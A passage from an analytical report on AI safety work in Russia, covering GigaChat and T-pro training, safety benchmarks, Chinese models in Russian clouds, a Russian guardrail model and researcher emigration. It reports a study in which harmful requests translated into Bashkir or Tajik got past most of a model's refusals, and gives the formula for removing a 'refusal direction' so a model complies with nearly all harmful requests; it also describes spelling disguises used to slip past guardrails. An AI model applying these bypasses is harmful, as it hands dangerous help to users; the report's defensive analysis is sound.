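Both companies used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in May 2023. It does the same job as RLHF with less machinery. In RLHF, the main model learns to earn high scores from the reward model without straying too far from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The best possible result of that training has a known form:

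π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × *e*^(*r*/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and π_ref is the same probability for the reference model. The reward is *r*, β sets how heavily straying counts against the model, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r* = β log(π/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The developer can therefore calculate a score for each answer from the model's own probabilities, and doesn't need a reward model to train on the comparison. Let *g* be log(π/π_ref), with *g*₊ for the preferred answer and *g*₋ for the rejected one. DPO adjusts the model to make this loss small:

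loss = log(1 + *e*^(β*g*₋ − β*g*₊))

The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends only on the gap between them, however, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Mamedov and colleagues blamed this for invented facts and unstable training. They gave the two answers separate weights, β₊ and β₋, and added a term that rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely:

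loss = log(1 + *e*^(β₋*g*₋ − β₊*g*₊)) − *g*₊

The paper prints the last term with a plus sign, which must be a mistake. A plus sign would lower the probability of good answers, and the accompanying text describes a term that needs a minus sign.

The table shows the effect when every β is 0.5. Both runs make the preferred answer four times as likely as the rejected one.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | DPO loss | Sber's loss |
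|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Run A | 2% | 0.5% | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Run B | 0.5% | 0.125% | 0.41 | 1.10 |

Ordinary DPO scores the two runs equally, even though both answers in run B have lost probability to other text that was never part of a comparison. Sber's version scores run A much higher.

The same formula trains the model to refuse a request for help with a poison if the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is a recipe. Run B would then make both answers less likely, so Sber's repair could help with safety even though the team made it for other reasons. As with RLHF, any safety gain depends on which pairs of answers the developer uses.

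T-Tech built 100,000 pairs. T-pro generated 16 answers to each instruction, and T-Tech paired the answer the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The instructions came from six fields: mathematics, code, science, writing, general knowledge and general instructions. None of these is a safety category, though the last could have included some harmful requests. This stage took 28 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 900 chip-hours, which would cost a few thousand dollars at ordinary rental prices. Adding several thousand pairs about harmful requests would have cost very little by comparison, so a shortage of computing power can't explain leaving them out.

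### What the two companies report about safety

Sber reports more safety work than T-Tech. Professional annotators judged its example dialogues for safety, accuracy and how well they followed instructions. The hosted version of GigaChat has what the GigaChat paper calls a "censorship filter" for inappropriate content. The paper doesn't describe how the filter works or how often it fails, and people who download the open weights don't get the filter.

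Sber also reports a harmlessness score from ruHHH, a test adapted from one by Anthropic and included in a Russian set of tests called MERA. The model is shown two answers to a request and must choose the more helpful, more honest or more harmless one, depending on the question. GigaChat 2 MAX chose the more harmless answer 94.8 per cent of the time. That equals the human score and slightly exceeds the 93.1 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

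The result is weaker evidence than it looks. All the harmlessness scores in the paper are multiples of one fifty-eighth, so the test apparently has only 58 questions and GigaChat beat Claude by one question. With so few questions, the margin of error covers scores from about 86 to 98 per cent. The test also measures whether a model can recognise the safer answer, and a model that can may still write harmful instructions when a user asks for them.

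The 20-billion-parameter model got 32 of the 58 questions right after pretraining alone, hardly better than guessing, and 44 after it was also trained on the example dialogues. Sber's modified DPO then raised the score to 46, a gain that could easily be chance.

T-Tech writes much less about safety. Its ethical statement mentions "toxicity and safety filtering during post-training" but doesn't specify what the filter removed. The public demo has no filter beyond what the models themselves have learned. In the appendices, T-Tech reports results on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Its reward model, which graded T-pro's answers during training, scored 0.89 in the safety category, second among the five compared. The reward model can therefore usually distinguish a safe answer from an unsafe one, but the paper gives no such score for T-pro itself.

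T-Tech checked other effects of adapting Qwen, including on English mathematics, where accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 80.8 to 76.5 per cent. It reports no equivalent check on refusals, the result most needed to test the inheritance view. Anyone with the hardware could run that check by sending the same harmful requests to T-pro and Qwen3-32B, which T-Tech's demo already runs side by side.

T-pro may well have kept many of the refusals. It learned from answers by Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, which have had some safety training, and its reward model favours safe answers. But *Safety Tax* found that reasoning training alone can make a model less safe, and T-Tech put T-pro through several rounds of training with a heavy emphasis on reasoning and mathematics.

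By 2026, leading frontier developers were publishing long safety reports, often called system cards, with their major releases. These reports typically cover how often the model helps with harmful requests, how well its safeguards resist deliberate attack, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives its testers. Neither Russian paper contains tests on weapons or deception. Much of the difference is reasonable, since a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 needs less scrutiny than the strongest models of 2026. But a basic test of refusals takes only an afternoon, so it is reasonable to expect one even for a weaker model.

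### Newer models from Sber and Yandex

Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026 and let developers download it, as Vedomosti reported in *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026). It has 432 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the open model in the 2025 paper. IT Brief UK calls its architecture proprietary. The combination of components may be Sber's own, but the GigaChat 3.5 Ultra model card lists two that others had published. Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory, was published by DeepSeek in May 2024. Gated DeltaNet, which processes long texts with less computation, was published by researchers at MIT and Nvidia in December 2024.

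The GigaChat model card compares the previous version, 3.1 Ultra, with a DeepSeek model from March 2025. GigaChat averaged 81.6 on four conversation tests and DeepSeek averaged 74.4. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) provides some outside evidence on the model's safety. It places the model 22nd overall on the MERA leaderboard, 20th for recognising hate speech and 27th on ruHHH, so its safety-related results are roughly in line with its general ability. However, it came 65th on a test of ethical judgement. Like ruHHH, the hate speech and ethics tests deal mostly with recognising bad content.

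Yandex is harder to assess. Mamedov and colleagues, who work for its competitor Sber, complain that the YandexGPT models "lack transparency regarding their training methodologies and architectural details", though Sber also keeps the training data for its own best models secret. T-Tech's comparison gives YandexGPT 5 Pro's scores for knowledge, conversation and mathematics but reports no safety scores for any model. Yandex could still be doing a great deal of unpublished safety work on its consumer assistant, and complaints from its tens of millions of users would give it a reason to.

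### Chinese models in Russian data centres

Many Russian businesses run unmodified Chinese models instead of domestic ones. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that customers of MTS Web Services, a large cloud provider, used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. Qwen accounted for 261.1 billion, GLM for 91.2 billion and Kimi for 81.4 billion. These add up to 433.7 billion, more than the reported total, so at least one of the figures must be imprecise.

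On Yandex's own platform for businesses, Qwen accounted for 21.2 per cent of token use and DeepSeek for 13.5 per cent, together more than a third. OpenAI's open-weight models accounted for 7.5 per cent. The figures cover only business customers of cloud platforms, not people chatting with Alice or GigaChat, so they don't show that Chinese models dominate Russian AI as a whole.

The Valdai Club, a Moscow discussion forum with close ties to the government, expects Chinese models to remain attractive. According to Sputnik, the club argues in a December 2026 report that the models' open weights suit a country short of computing power. It adds that Chinese engineers have learned to make do with a mixture of chips, which could help Russian engineers do the same.

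The inheritance view fits these customers better than it fits T-Tech. A business that runs Qwen unmodified gets all the refusals that Alibaba trained into it, but not the protection that a frontier developer adds around a hosted model, such as request filters and staff who look for signs of abuse. Alibaba can't see what a customer in Moscow asks a copy of Qwen running on a Russian server, so any monitoring is up to the cloud provider or the customer.

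### Refusals in other languages

Even an unmodified model may refuse less often in some languages than in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model, on harmful requests in five languages. Ivanova used Google's translation service to translate a standard set of English requests into Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers, most of them in Russia. Yoruba, a West African language, served as a comparison from earlier research.

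| Language of the request | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| English | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% |

A person could therefore get round most of the model's refusals by writing in Bashkir, without any technical skill. To find out why, Ivanova looked for the model's refusal direction. This is the average internal activity for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, the same kind of subtraction that beginners use to find a direction for happiness. If *d* is that direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from the model's activity *h* gives

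*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*.

Removing the English direction made the model comply with nearly every harmful request in all four languages Ivanova tested this way. Removing the Belarusian direction worked almost as well. The directions found from Bashkir and Tajik requests had much less effect. After Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction, the model complied with 72 per cent of harmful requests in Bashkir, fewer than before. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model's activity for harmful and harmless requests overlaps so much that the difference between the two averages is of little use.

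Ivanova also added the English direction, which makes a model more likely to refuse. Compliance fell from about 25 to 1 per cent in Belarusian, but only to 41 per cent in Bashkir and 43 per cent in Tajik. This is a practical safety use for the kind of steering T-Tech's researchers have already used on Gemma, although it may also make a model refuse harmless requests.

The study covers one model. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi but is not a native speaker of the languages tested, so some answers counted as compliance may have been confused responses to garbled requests. Russian was not tested, though it was included in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues that Ivanova extended, where Yoruba was the language with strikingly weak refusals. Qwen was trained on far more Russian text than Bashkir, so its refusals in Russian are probably closer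 to those in English. The risk is greater when people use Russia's minority languages, whether they speak them or use a translation program to get a forbidden answer.

### A Russian guardrail

A guardrail model labels each request or answer safe or unsafe, and the surrounding application decides whether to block it. This protection doesn't depend on the main model refusing. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin's *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guardrail that their Russian team, HiveTraceLab, built because published guardrails had been tested so little on attacks in Russian. The paper also reports that WildGuard, the American guardrail Ivanova used to classify answers, caught 90.9 per cent of harmful requests in one English test but 73.6 per cent in the Russian version, which is a reason for caution about Ivanova's figures. WildGuard's labels could be even less accurate in Tajik.

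HiveTraceGuard-Pro has only 0.6 billion parameters, and nearly everything in it comes from abroad. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and trained it on 464,092 examples, about 60 per cent in Russian and the rest in English. Sources included WildGuard's training data, attacks that people had written against Anthropic's models, and templates from two testing tools, Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak. Training took five and a half hours on a single A100 chip.

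People disguise requests by typing Russian words on an English keyboard layout, spelling them in Latin letters or scattering symbols through them. Oblakov and colleagues applied eight such disguises to both harmless and harmful examples so that the model wouldn't learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of bad intent. They got some of the new harmful text they needed from versions of Qwen that other people had modified to remove refusals.

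HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third in a comparison of 35 guardrails on 19 groups of tests, behind Chinese models several times its size. Three of the groups were its developers' own, and on the 16 public ones it came fifth. In one test it caught 99.9 per cent of Russian prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions, but more than a quarter of that test overlapped with its training data.

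Oblakov and colleagues point out these weaknesses themselves. They also set aside 156 Russian dialogues before starting work and ran the finished model on them only once. The model caught 142 of the 156 attacks, but it also wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56 per cent), compared with 4 per cent on a test the team had consulted during development. The team reported both rates, which shows that, like the AIRI group, it can tell when a test is too easy.

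The guardrail is of limited use against the most serious dangers. It checks one message at a time, and the team hasn't tested it on AI agents that take many steps to complete a task. Its categories of harm include weapons, cybercrime and self-harm, but also politics and religion, where what counts as unsafe depends on who decides. The policy text that comes with the downloadable model includes one more category, which accounts for 2,948 training examples and which the paper leaves out.

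### How long the methods took to arrive

The test described earlier compares the time from a method's publication to its first documented use by the same developer. For T-Tech, the lags below are measured to December 2025, when the T-pro paper appeared. The company may have used the methods months before describing them, so these lags are upper limits. For the two safety methods whose use the paper doesn't report, the lags are lower limits.

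| Method | Published | Reported use in T-pro 2.0 | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: training on worked reasoning, as in DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 11 |
| Capability: knockout tournaments to rank answers | January 2025 | Yes | 11 |
| Capability: EAGLE drafting | January 2024 | Yes | 23 |
| Safety: RewardBench 2's safety category | June 2025 | On the reward model only | 6 |
| Safety: HarmBench, a test of harmful requests | February 2024 | No | At least 22 |
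| Safety: a guardrail model, as in Meta's Llama Guard | December 2023 | No | At least 24 |

The median delay is 11 months for capability methods and at least 22 for safety methods, which supports the view that safety knowledge arrives later. However, the fastest method to arrive was a safety test, which reached T-Tech in six months because it was one category in a benchmark the team wanted for other reasons.

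The result depends on the choice of methods. T-Tech's researchers started using sparse autoencoders about a year after others introduced them for language models. If sparse autoencoders replace HarmBench in the table, the safety median drops to 12 months and the difference nearly disappears. But the researchers applied them to Google's model, which is a shallower use than building EAGLE into T-pro.

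Sber's record is closer to parity. DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts took about 18 months to reach the GigaChat paper of July 2025, and a Tencent method for inventing varied training problems took 13. Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning on 10 September 2026, 20 months after DeepSeek's R1. The median lag for these three capability methods is 18 months. According to Vedomosti, Sber presented its reasoning model as the only Russian open model with a reasoning mode. That is true only if T-Tech's T-pro doesn't count as Russian. T-Tech had offered a reasoning mode at least nine months earlier by starting from a Chinese model that already had one.

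Anthropic's harmlessness test came out in December 2021, and the Russian version followed about 25 months later, in work led by a researcher who also contributed to GigaChat. The finding that a router's choices reveal what a text is about dates from October 2024, and Sber's team applied it to their own model within nine months. The GigaChat paper, published 17 months after HarmBench, reports no similar test. The median lag for safety work is therefore at least 17 months, about the same as for capability.

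Safety methods reached both companies quickly when they came as part of something else, such as a general benchmark or a study of how the model works. Methods that require a separate decision to look for harm in the finished model didn't appear. HiveTraceGuard-Pro shows that Russian engineers can make and test such safeguards cheaply, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for their absence from T-pro. Isolation may not explain it either, since a small Texas company that adapted Qwen for its customers might publish no more about safety than T-Tech did, but nobody has made that comparison.

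## Emigration of Russian researchers after 2022

Several thousand researchers have probably left Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI researchers among them, or of those who worked on safety. If much safety skill is tacit, these departures could harm safety work in Russia more than losing access to conferences does. But someone who leaves a Moscow laboratory may find an employer abroad who pays for safety research, which few Russian employers do.

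### How many people left

The usual estimate of the share of programmers who left Russia, 11 to 28 per cent, comes from *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022). Wachs began with 15,543 developers who listed a location in Russia on their GitHub profiles in February 2021 and had made at least 100 changes to public code over the previous two years. In November 2022 Wachs checked their profiles again, along with those of developers from ten other countries in the region.

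| Profile in November 2022 | Russia | Comparison countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% | 8.3 points |
| Gives no usable location | 13.2% | 2.4% | 10.8 points |
| Deleted | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 point |
| All three | 27.8% | 7.8% | 20.0 points |

The lower figure covers people who named a new country, and the higher one adds those whose location Wachs could no longer determine. Many who hid their location may still live in Russia, since "Moscow" on a profile can put off foreign clients. For the same reason, some may have named a country they never moved to. People also emigrate in peacetime, so the last column is a better guide to the effect of the war. The Russian government estimated that up to 10 per cent of IT specialists had left by December 2022. The loss of active developers was therefore probably closer to a tenth than a quarter, and most of those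 who left were not AI researchers.

The claim that Russia lost 50,000 researchers in five years comes from Valentin Parmon, a vice president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Lost 50K Scientists in 5 Years* (2023). Parmon was talking about people who left science, including those who took other jobs in Russia, though Chemistry World's *Exodus of scientists from Russia has passed 50,000 since 2018* treats the figure as a count of emigrants. In the Gaidar Institute's *Irina Dezhina Explains the Reasons for a Reduction*, the economist Irina Dezhina similarly expected people to leave research for more attractive work rather than for other countries. Russia's research workforce, including technicians and support staff, fell from about 708,000 in 2017 to 663,000 in 2021. That decline, which came before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, probably accounts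 for most of Parmon's 50,000.

Russia's official count of researchers barely changed between 2021 and early 2024. It rose by 0.2 per cent in 2022, according to the Higher School of Economics' *Кадры российской науки* (2023). Litnarovych's *Russia Faces Talent Drain as War and Repression Drive Scientists Abroad* reports 338,900 researchers by early 2024, 1,800 fewer than in 2021. Many researchers could still have emigrated, because a new graduate who replaces a professor counts the same in these totals.

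Another popular claim is that the exodus has grown fivefold since 2012. The claim dates from April 2021, ten months before the invasion, although copies of the story carry later dates. In The Moscow Times' *Exodus of Russian Researchers Grew Fivefold Since 2012* (2021), an Academy official, Nikolai Dolgushkin, put emigration at 14,000 in 2012 and almost 70,000 in 2020. His figures also cover other "highly qualified specialists". They can't be for researchers alone, because Russia had 348,000 researchers in 2019 and would have lost them all in five years at 70,000 a year. It isn't clear how the Academy reached its estimate.

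Publication records give much smaller numbers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) used ORCID, a database in which researchers list their employers, to estimate that at least 2,500 researchers had left Russia by late 2023. Only about 600 had profiles showing a move abroad. The newspaper raised this to 1,600 because people are slow to update their profiles, then added 900 who had lost a Russian post, listed a new country or deleted their Russian employment. It calls the total conservative, though some of those 900 may never have left. But only 20 to 30 per cent of researchers at leading universities had a profile at all, so the database must have missed many emigrants.

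A Higher School of Economics study put the loss at about 0.8 per cent of researchers, or about 2,700 people if applied to the official headcount, according to Goble (2025) in *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years*. Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, cites estimates of 6,000 to 10,000 but warns that the true number is almost impossible to establish because many have since returned. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, in *Scientists Are Fleeing russia Like in the 1990s* (2025), claims that more than 60,000 left in six years and lists computer scientists among the worst-affected groups. That figure comes from a party to the war and is far above any count based on named people or profiles. A reasonable estimate is that Russia has lost between 1 and 3 per cent of its researchers to emigration.

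### Heavier losses at the top

Leading institutions lost a much larger share. T-invariant, a science news outlet that Orlova runs, traced where researchers from the sanctioned universities Skoltech and MIPT now work. It published the Skoltech figures in *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force*, and BlackSeaNews's *Четверть ученых попавшего под санкции МФТИ уехала за границу* (2026) repeats its MIPT figures.

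| Where pre-war researchers are now | Skoltech | MIPT |
|---|---|---|
| Same university | 141 (39%) | 250 (43%) |
| Abroad | 121 (34%) | 129 (22%) |
| Elsewhere in Russia | 63 (18%) | 158 (27%) |
| Other or unknown | 33 (9%) | 40 (7%) |
| Total | 358 | 577 |

An earlier count found far fewer departures from Skoltech. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The great Russian brain drain* (2023) identified 270 academics who had left top universities in Moscow and St Petersburg in the first 18 months of the war. Of these, 32 came from Skoltech, according to SLDinfo's *Putin's War* (2025). The newspaper listed only people whose break with Russia it could confirm from open sources, whereas T-invariant looked up everyone's current employer several years later. T-invariant's count is more complete, but it also includes people who would have moved anyway, as young researchers on short contracts often do.

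Foreigners account for much of the gap in departure rates between Skoltech and MIPT. At Skoltech, 37 of the 51 foreign researchers left Russia, compared with 84 of the 307 Russians (27 per cent). The rate for Russians was not much above MIPT's overall rate. T-invariant suggests that Russians found it harder to get equivalent posts abroad.

The people who left were often the most accomplished. MIPT's emigrants had a median of 1,090 citations, and the researchers who stayed in Russia had 391. About 40 per cent of those who stayed at MIPT published nothing in a major international index between 2024 and 2026, compared with 12 per cent of emigrants. The citation gap is better evidence of ability, because sanctions make it harder to publish from MIPT. In response to the sanctions, 28 of the 250 who stayed now give their employer as the "Moscow Center for Advanced Studies", which has no website.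 MIPT's documents recommend this name when authors can't name the university. Someone counting affiliations could mistake this for a departure, as with the "AXXX" label on AIRI papers.

Wachs found a similar pattern among programmers. Those who named a new country made up 11 per cent of the Russian group but had written 14 per cent of the group's code changes and held a fifth of its working ties to developers abroad. The loss of ties may matter more for tacit knowledge than the loss of output, since people with foreign colleagues are the most likely to learn what papers leave out.

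None of this shows that AI researchers left at an unusual rate. Of the 129 emigrants from MIPT, 98 came from two schools, one for physics and one for biological and medical physics. Most of the university's AI researchers probably work in the other three schools, which lost 31 people in total, although the published figures don't give the size of each school.

### Burtsev, Skoltech and Yandex

Mikhail Burtsev, the scientific director of AIRI, signed a letter against the war, left Russia in September 2022 and joined the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences that December. Times Higher Education's *Exiled Russian scholar* (2024) gives professional reasons for the move. Many collaborators had refused to write joint papers, and losing access to GitHub was especially damaging. These refusals came almost two years before the United States sanctioned AIRI in August 2024, which made joint work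 illegal under American law.

Burtsev's post was one of ten that the London institute offered to physicists and mathematicians from Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. The post funds independent research, and Burtsev has mainly studied how language models handle long texts. His move took a senior scientist from AIRI to Britain but had little bearing on AI safety work in either country.

People began leaving Skoltech before any sanctions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership two days after the invasion. Victor Lempitsky, who taught deep learning and had led the computer vision group, flew to Armenia on 14 March 2022. American sanctions in August made the position of US citizens there almost impossible. Reiter reports in *'There's plenty of idiots on both sides of the Atlantic'* that the molecular biologist Konstantin Severinov and 16 other American faculty members left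 by early autumn. Six of the 14 scientists who led research at Skoltech's centres also left. Students left in two waves, one after the invasion and another after the government began drafting men in September.

Artem Isaev, who had come to Skoltech as a graduate student, took over Severinov's laboratory and had to deal with broken instruments and missing supplies instead of doing science. AI researchers depend less on chemicals and spare parts, but a member of Skoltech's AI centre told Reiter that Bosch, Huawei, Philips and Samsung had ended projects worth about $100,000 a year each. Those projects had also given researchers regular contact with engineers who build products.

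The Yandex split was larger. In February 2024 the Dutch parent company agreed to sell the Russian business for about $5.2 billion. According to the columnist Lionel Laurent, some 26,000 employees stayed with the Russian side, while about 1,300 already working abroad, in places such as Finland and Serbia, went to a separate company focused on AI. That was roughly 5 per cent of the combined staff. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder, said he had helped "thousands of engineers" to leave, but he was then asking the EU to lift its sanctions on him and had reason to stress this.

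The new company, now called Nebius, mainly rents out computing power for training and running AI models. It also took over Toloka, which organises people to label data and offers to test clients' models for harmful answers. In the best-documented transfer of Russian AI staff, most people therefore continued to do capability work after moving to another country.

### Whether relocation helps safety

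Soon after the invasion, an anonymous person trying to find jobs abroad for Russian AI researchers wrote online that moving as many as possible would be good for AI safety. The post gave no reasons, but two possible ones are that Russian developers would lose people who make models more capable, and that the emigrants could join laboratories that fund safety research. The researchers worked on language processing and computer vision, and mostly wanted jobs and help with moving.

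The opening section's formula, in which exposure lasts *d* + *s* − *c* months, helps to test this argument. Emigrants who join safety teams may shorten *d*, the time it takes to find a safeguard. Their absence from Moscow may lengthen *s*, the time before the safeguard is used there, because fewer people can apply it. Their absence may also lengthen *c*, the lag in capability, which would shorten exposure.

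In the earlier example with a downloaded model, exposure was 3 + 6 − 4 = 5 months. Departures do little to delay a download, so *c* stays at 4. Suppose the emigrants help to find the safeguard a month sooner. If it still takes six months to come into use in Moscow, exposure falls to four months. If a shortage of skilled staff means it takes nine months, exposure rises to seven. Relocation therefore helps the isolated developer only if the emigrants' work abroad brings the safeguard forward by more than their absence delays its use at home. Everyone else benefits from the earlier safeguard in either case, which supports the argument.

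A month is a generous guess, though, because few emigrants seem to go into safety. They left mostly for personal and political reasons. *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers*, in Research Professional News, describes an early survey of 217 emigrants from science and education, who gave politics, money and threats among their reasons. A Russian engineer who joins a frontier company is also more likely to work on capability than on safety, because most of the jobs are there. If the greatest danger comes from the most capable developers, moving a talented engineer from AIRI to one of them could increase that danger.

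The argument is more convincing about the work people leave behind. Skoltech's strategy to 2030 prioritises "Engineering AI", which includes generative models, multi-agent systems and elements of artificial general intelligence for industry. T-invariant found little sign of defence work at the university before 2022 but expects it to take some on. According to Laurent, about half of the 270 academics whom Novaya Gazeta Europe identified had signed an open letter against the war. If people with moral objections leave more readily, those who remain may be more willing to build military AI, and relocation would then reduce the talent available for it.

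The people who stayed in Russia include the AIRI group that published one of the sharpest tests of sparse autoencoders and the team that built HiveTraceGuard-Pro. A campaign to move everyone out of Russia would include them. They are also the people best placed to use foreign safety methods in Russian companies, so moving them would probably lengthen *s* more than moving the same number of other engineers.

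### Contact after people leave

Emigrants can keep teaching people in Russia. Burtsev continued to work with former colleagues after moving to London. *BABILong* (2024), a test of whether language models can use facts scattered through very long texts, lists Burtsev alongside co-authors at AIRI and MIPT. Mikhail Lebedev, a neuroscientist with Russian and American citizenship, resigned from Skoltech because of the sanctions but told Reiter that colleagues there could still ask for advice. Lebedev also kept teaching a course at Moscow State University. Igor Krichever, a mathematician who also held Russian and American citizenship, thought that American law forbade even advising a student in Russia. Because the rules are unclear, how much emigrants pass on may depend on how cautious they are.

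Ordinary contact between scientists in Russia and colleagues abroad has also suffered. One scientist told Reiter that emails sent from a Skoltech account to foreign colleagues went unanswered. Wachs noted that emigrants often connect their old and new countries, but doubted that many Russians would, partly because their most common destination was the United States and distance makes collaboration harder.

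The Russian state makes it riskier for researchers in Russia to stay in contact with those who have left. Orlova reports that by May 2026 it had declared at least 18 Western universities and educational programmes "undesirable", including Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Both are important centres of AI safety research. Working for an undesirable organisation is punishable by up to five years in prison, and sharing its material by a fine. A researcher in Moscow therefore has reason to hesitate before writing a paper with a friend who has moved to Berkeley. A law of June 2025 also requires foreigners to get approval from the FSB, Russia's main security service, before taking part in certain kinds of research.

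Treason cases frighten people more. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them on treason charges. Several had worked on hypersonic flight. According to Chemistry World, colleagues at one of their institutes wrote that the alleged crimes were normal scientific activities such as giving talks and publishing papers abroad. Contact with countries friendly to Russia does not protect scientists, since the physicist Dmitry Kolker was accused of revealing secrets to China.

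Researchers disagree about how far this threatens people in civilian fields. A pseudonymous mathematics professor in Starost (2026), *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time*, knows of nobody without access to secrets who was imprisoned for treason merely for talking to foreigners. The sociologist Dmitry Dubrovsky replies that nobody can be sure what counts as secret, because the prosecution's own expert decides. The cases in Starost and Orlova do not concern AI research. Studying refusals in an open-weight chatbot probably carries little risk, but testing a military system for weaknesses carries a serious one. The chilling effect may still reach people doing either, and it would be worst for safety testers, whose job is to find weaknesses and tell others about them.

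Leaving has also become harder. Orlova describes long security checks, visa restrictions and a crowded academic job market in the West, and says that many who left in protest have gone back. According to T-invariant, researchers who have worked at Skoltech now find it extremely difficult to get jobs in Europe or the United States, and some Israeli computer science departments exclude them from sensitive projects. Even so, Meduza's *Four years after Russia's wartime exodus began, another wave may be starting* (2026) reports that Russians are again leaving in large numbers. MIPT spent decades preparing many of its students to work at leading foreign technology companies, but Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia's leading technical universities internationally* (2026) describes this model as now at risk.

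Researchers who return to Russia could spread safety know-how. Someone who goes home after two years on a foreign safety team brings back the kind of skill that Moscow physicists once brought to Glasgow. Visa refusals prevent this. They also keep capability researchers in Russia, although advocates of relocation want them to leave.

Safety knowledge may also reach Russia through China. Orlova reports that Russians now write more joint papers with Chinese scientists than with those of any other country, and that about 22,000 Russians were studying in China in 2025–2026. Those students could learn safety methods from the people who train the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Russian companies adapt, if their hosts teach the subject. MIPT has also been negotiating joint AI degrees with a university in Abu Dhabi.

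### Emigrants in safety research

No published study shows whether safety specialists left Russia at a higher rate than other AI researchers, and there may have been too few specialists to tell. If Russia had 20 before the war and five emigrated, the rate would be 25 per cent, with a margin of error from about 10 to 50 per cent, which would include the rates at both MIPT and Skoltech.

Individual cases are also hard to find. One is the researcher who lost a foreign safety grant in 2022, but whose destination is unknown. Elena Voita's path from Moscow to interpretability is a clearer example, though it began before the war. Voita worked at Yandex Research, took a doctorate at Edinburgh and then, at Meta, studied what individual neurons in language models respond to. Voita also turned lectures from Yandex's data school into a free online course with material on analysing how language models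 work. Anyone in Russia who can reach the site can still use the course, but it doesn't provide feedback on students' experiments.

General readers can find Russian translations of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, two of the best-known books on the dangers of advanced AI. Volunteers have also translated essays on alignment. Nobody seems to have counted how many people take safety courses in Russian or belong to Russian-speaking safety groups, or how many of them still live in Russia. Specialists can read the English originals, so translations probably matter most for students who have not yet chosen a field. To do useful work, those students would then need a supervisor. A Russian-speaking emigrant could supervise them by video call at little cost, if both were willing to take the legal risk.

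## Iran and North Korea

American sanctions apply to both Iran and North Korea, but the two countries' own governments do more to determine what researchers there can read, download or ask a foreign model. Iran's government cut international internet access when war began on 28 February 2026, and most people there went without it for 88 days. Most North Koreans have never had it. Researchers in Russia, by contrast, can usually still make video calls to colleagues who have emigrated.

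Iranian universities nevertheless publish research on AI safety. Researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran have done a kind of testing that the papers on Russia's T-pro and GigaChat do not report. Outsiders know of no comparable work in North Korea, but they see very little of what North Koreans write.

### Interpretability research in Tehran

Language models often miscount long lists. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the limited number of layers in a model, since the model counts as the text passes from one layer to the next. They address this by having the model split a long list into short ones and count each separately. All eight authors work at Sharif.

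Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) built their own interpretability tool, CountScope, for a related study, *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They found that individual tokens and parts of images carry a running count, which researchers can extract and transfer. The study appeared at the CVPR conference in the same year that ICLR removed a paper by authors at a sanctioned Moscow institute. The United States has standing permissions for ordinary publishing with Iran, which may help explain why the two papers were treated differently.

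Researchers at the University of Tehran have also developed an interpretability method, with a colleague in Denmark. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond mainly to one culture. They gave four open-weight models text from six cultures, including Persian and Russian, and recorded how often each neuron was active on each. Dividing each frequency by the sum of all six gives the neuron's shares, *p*₁ to *p*₆, and its entropy is

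*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mostly on one culture's tokens. A neuron that is equally active on all six cultures has an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79. If it is active on 60 per cent of the Persian tokens and 1 per cent of the tokens from each of the other five, its entropy is about 0.39. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

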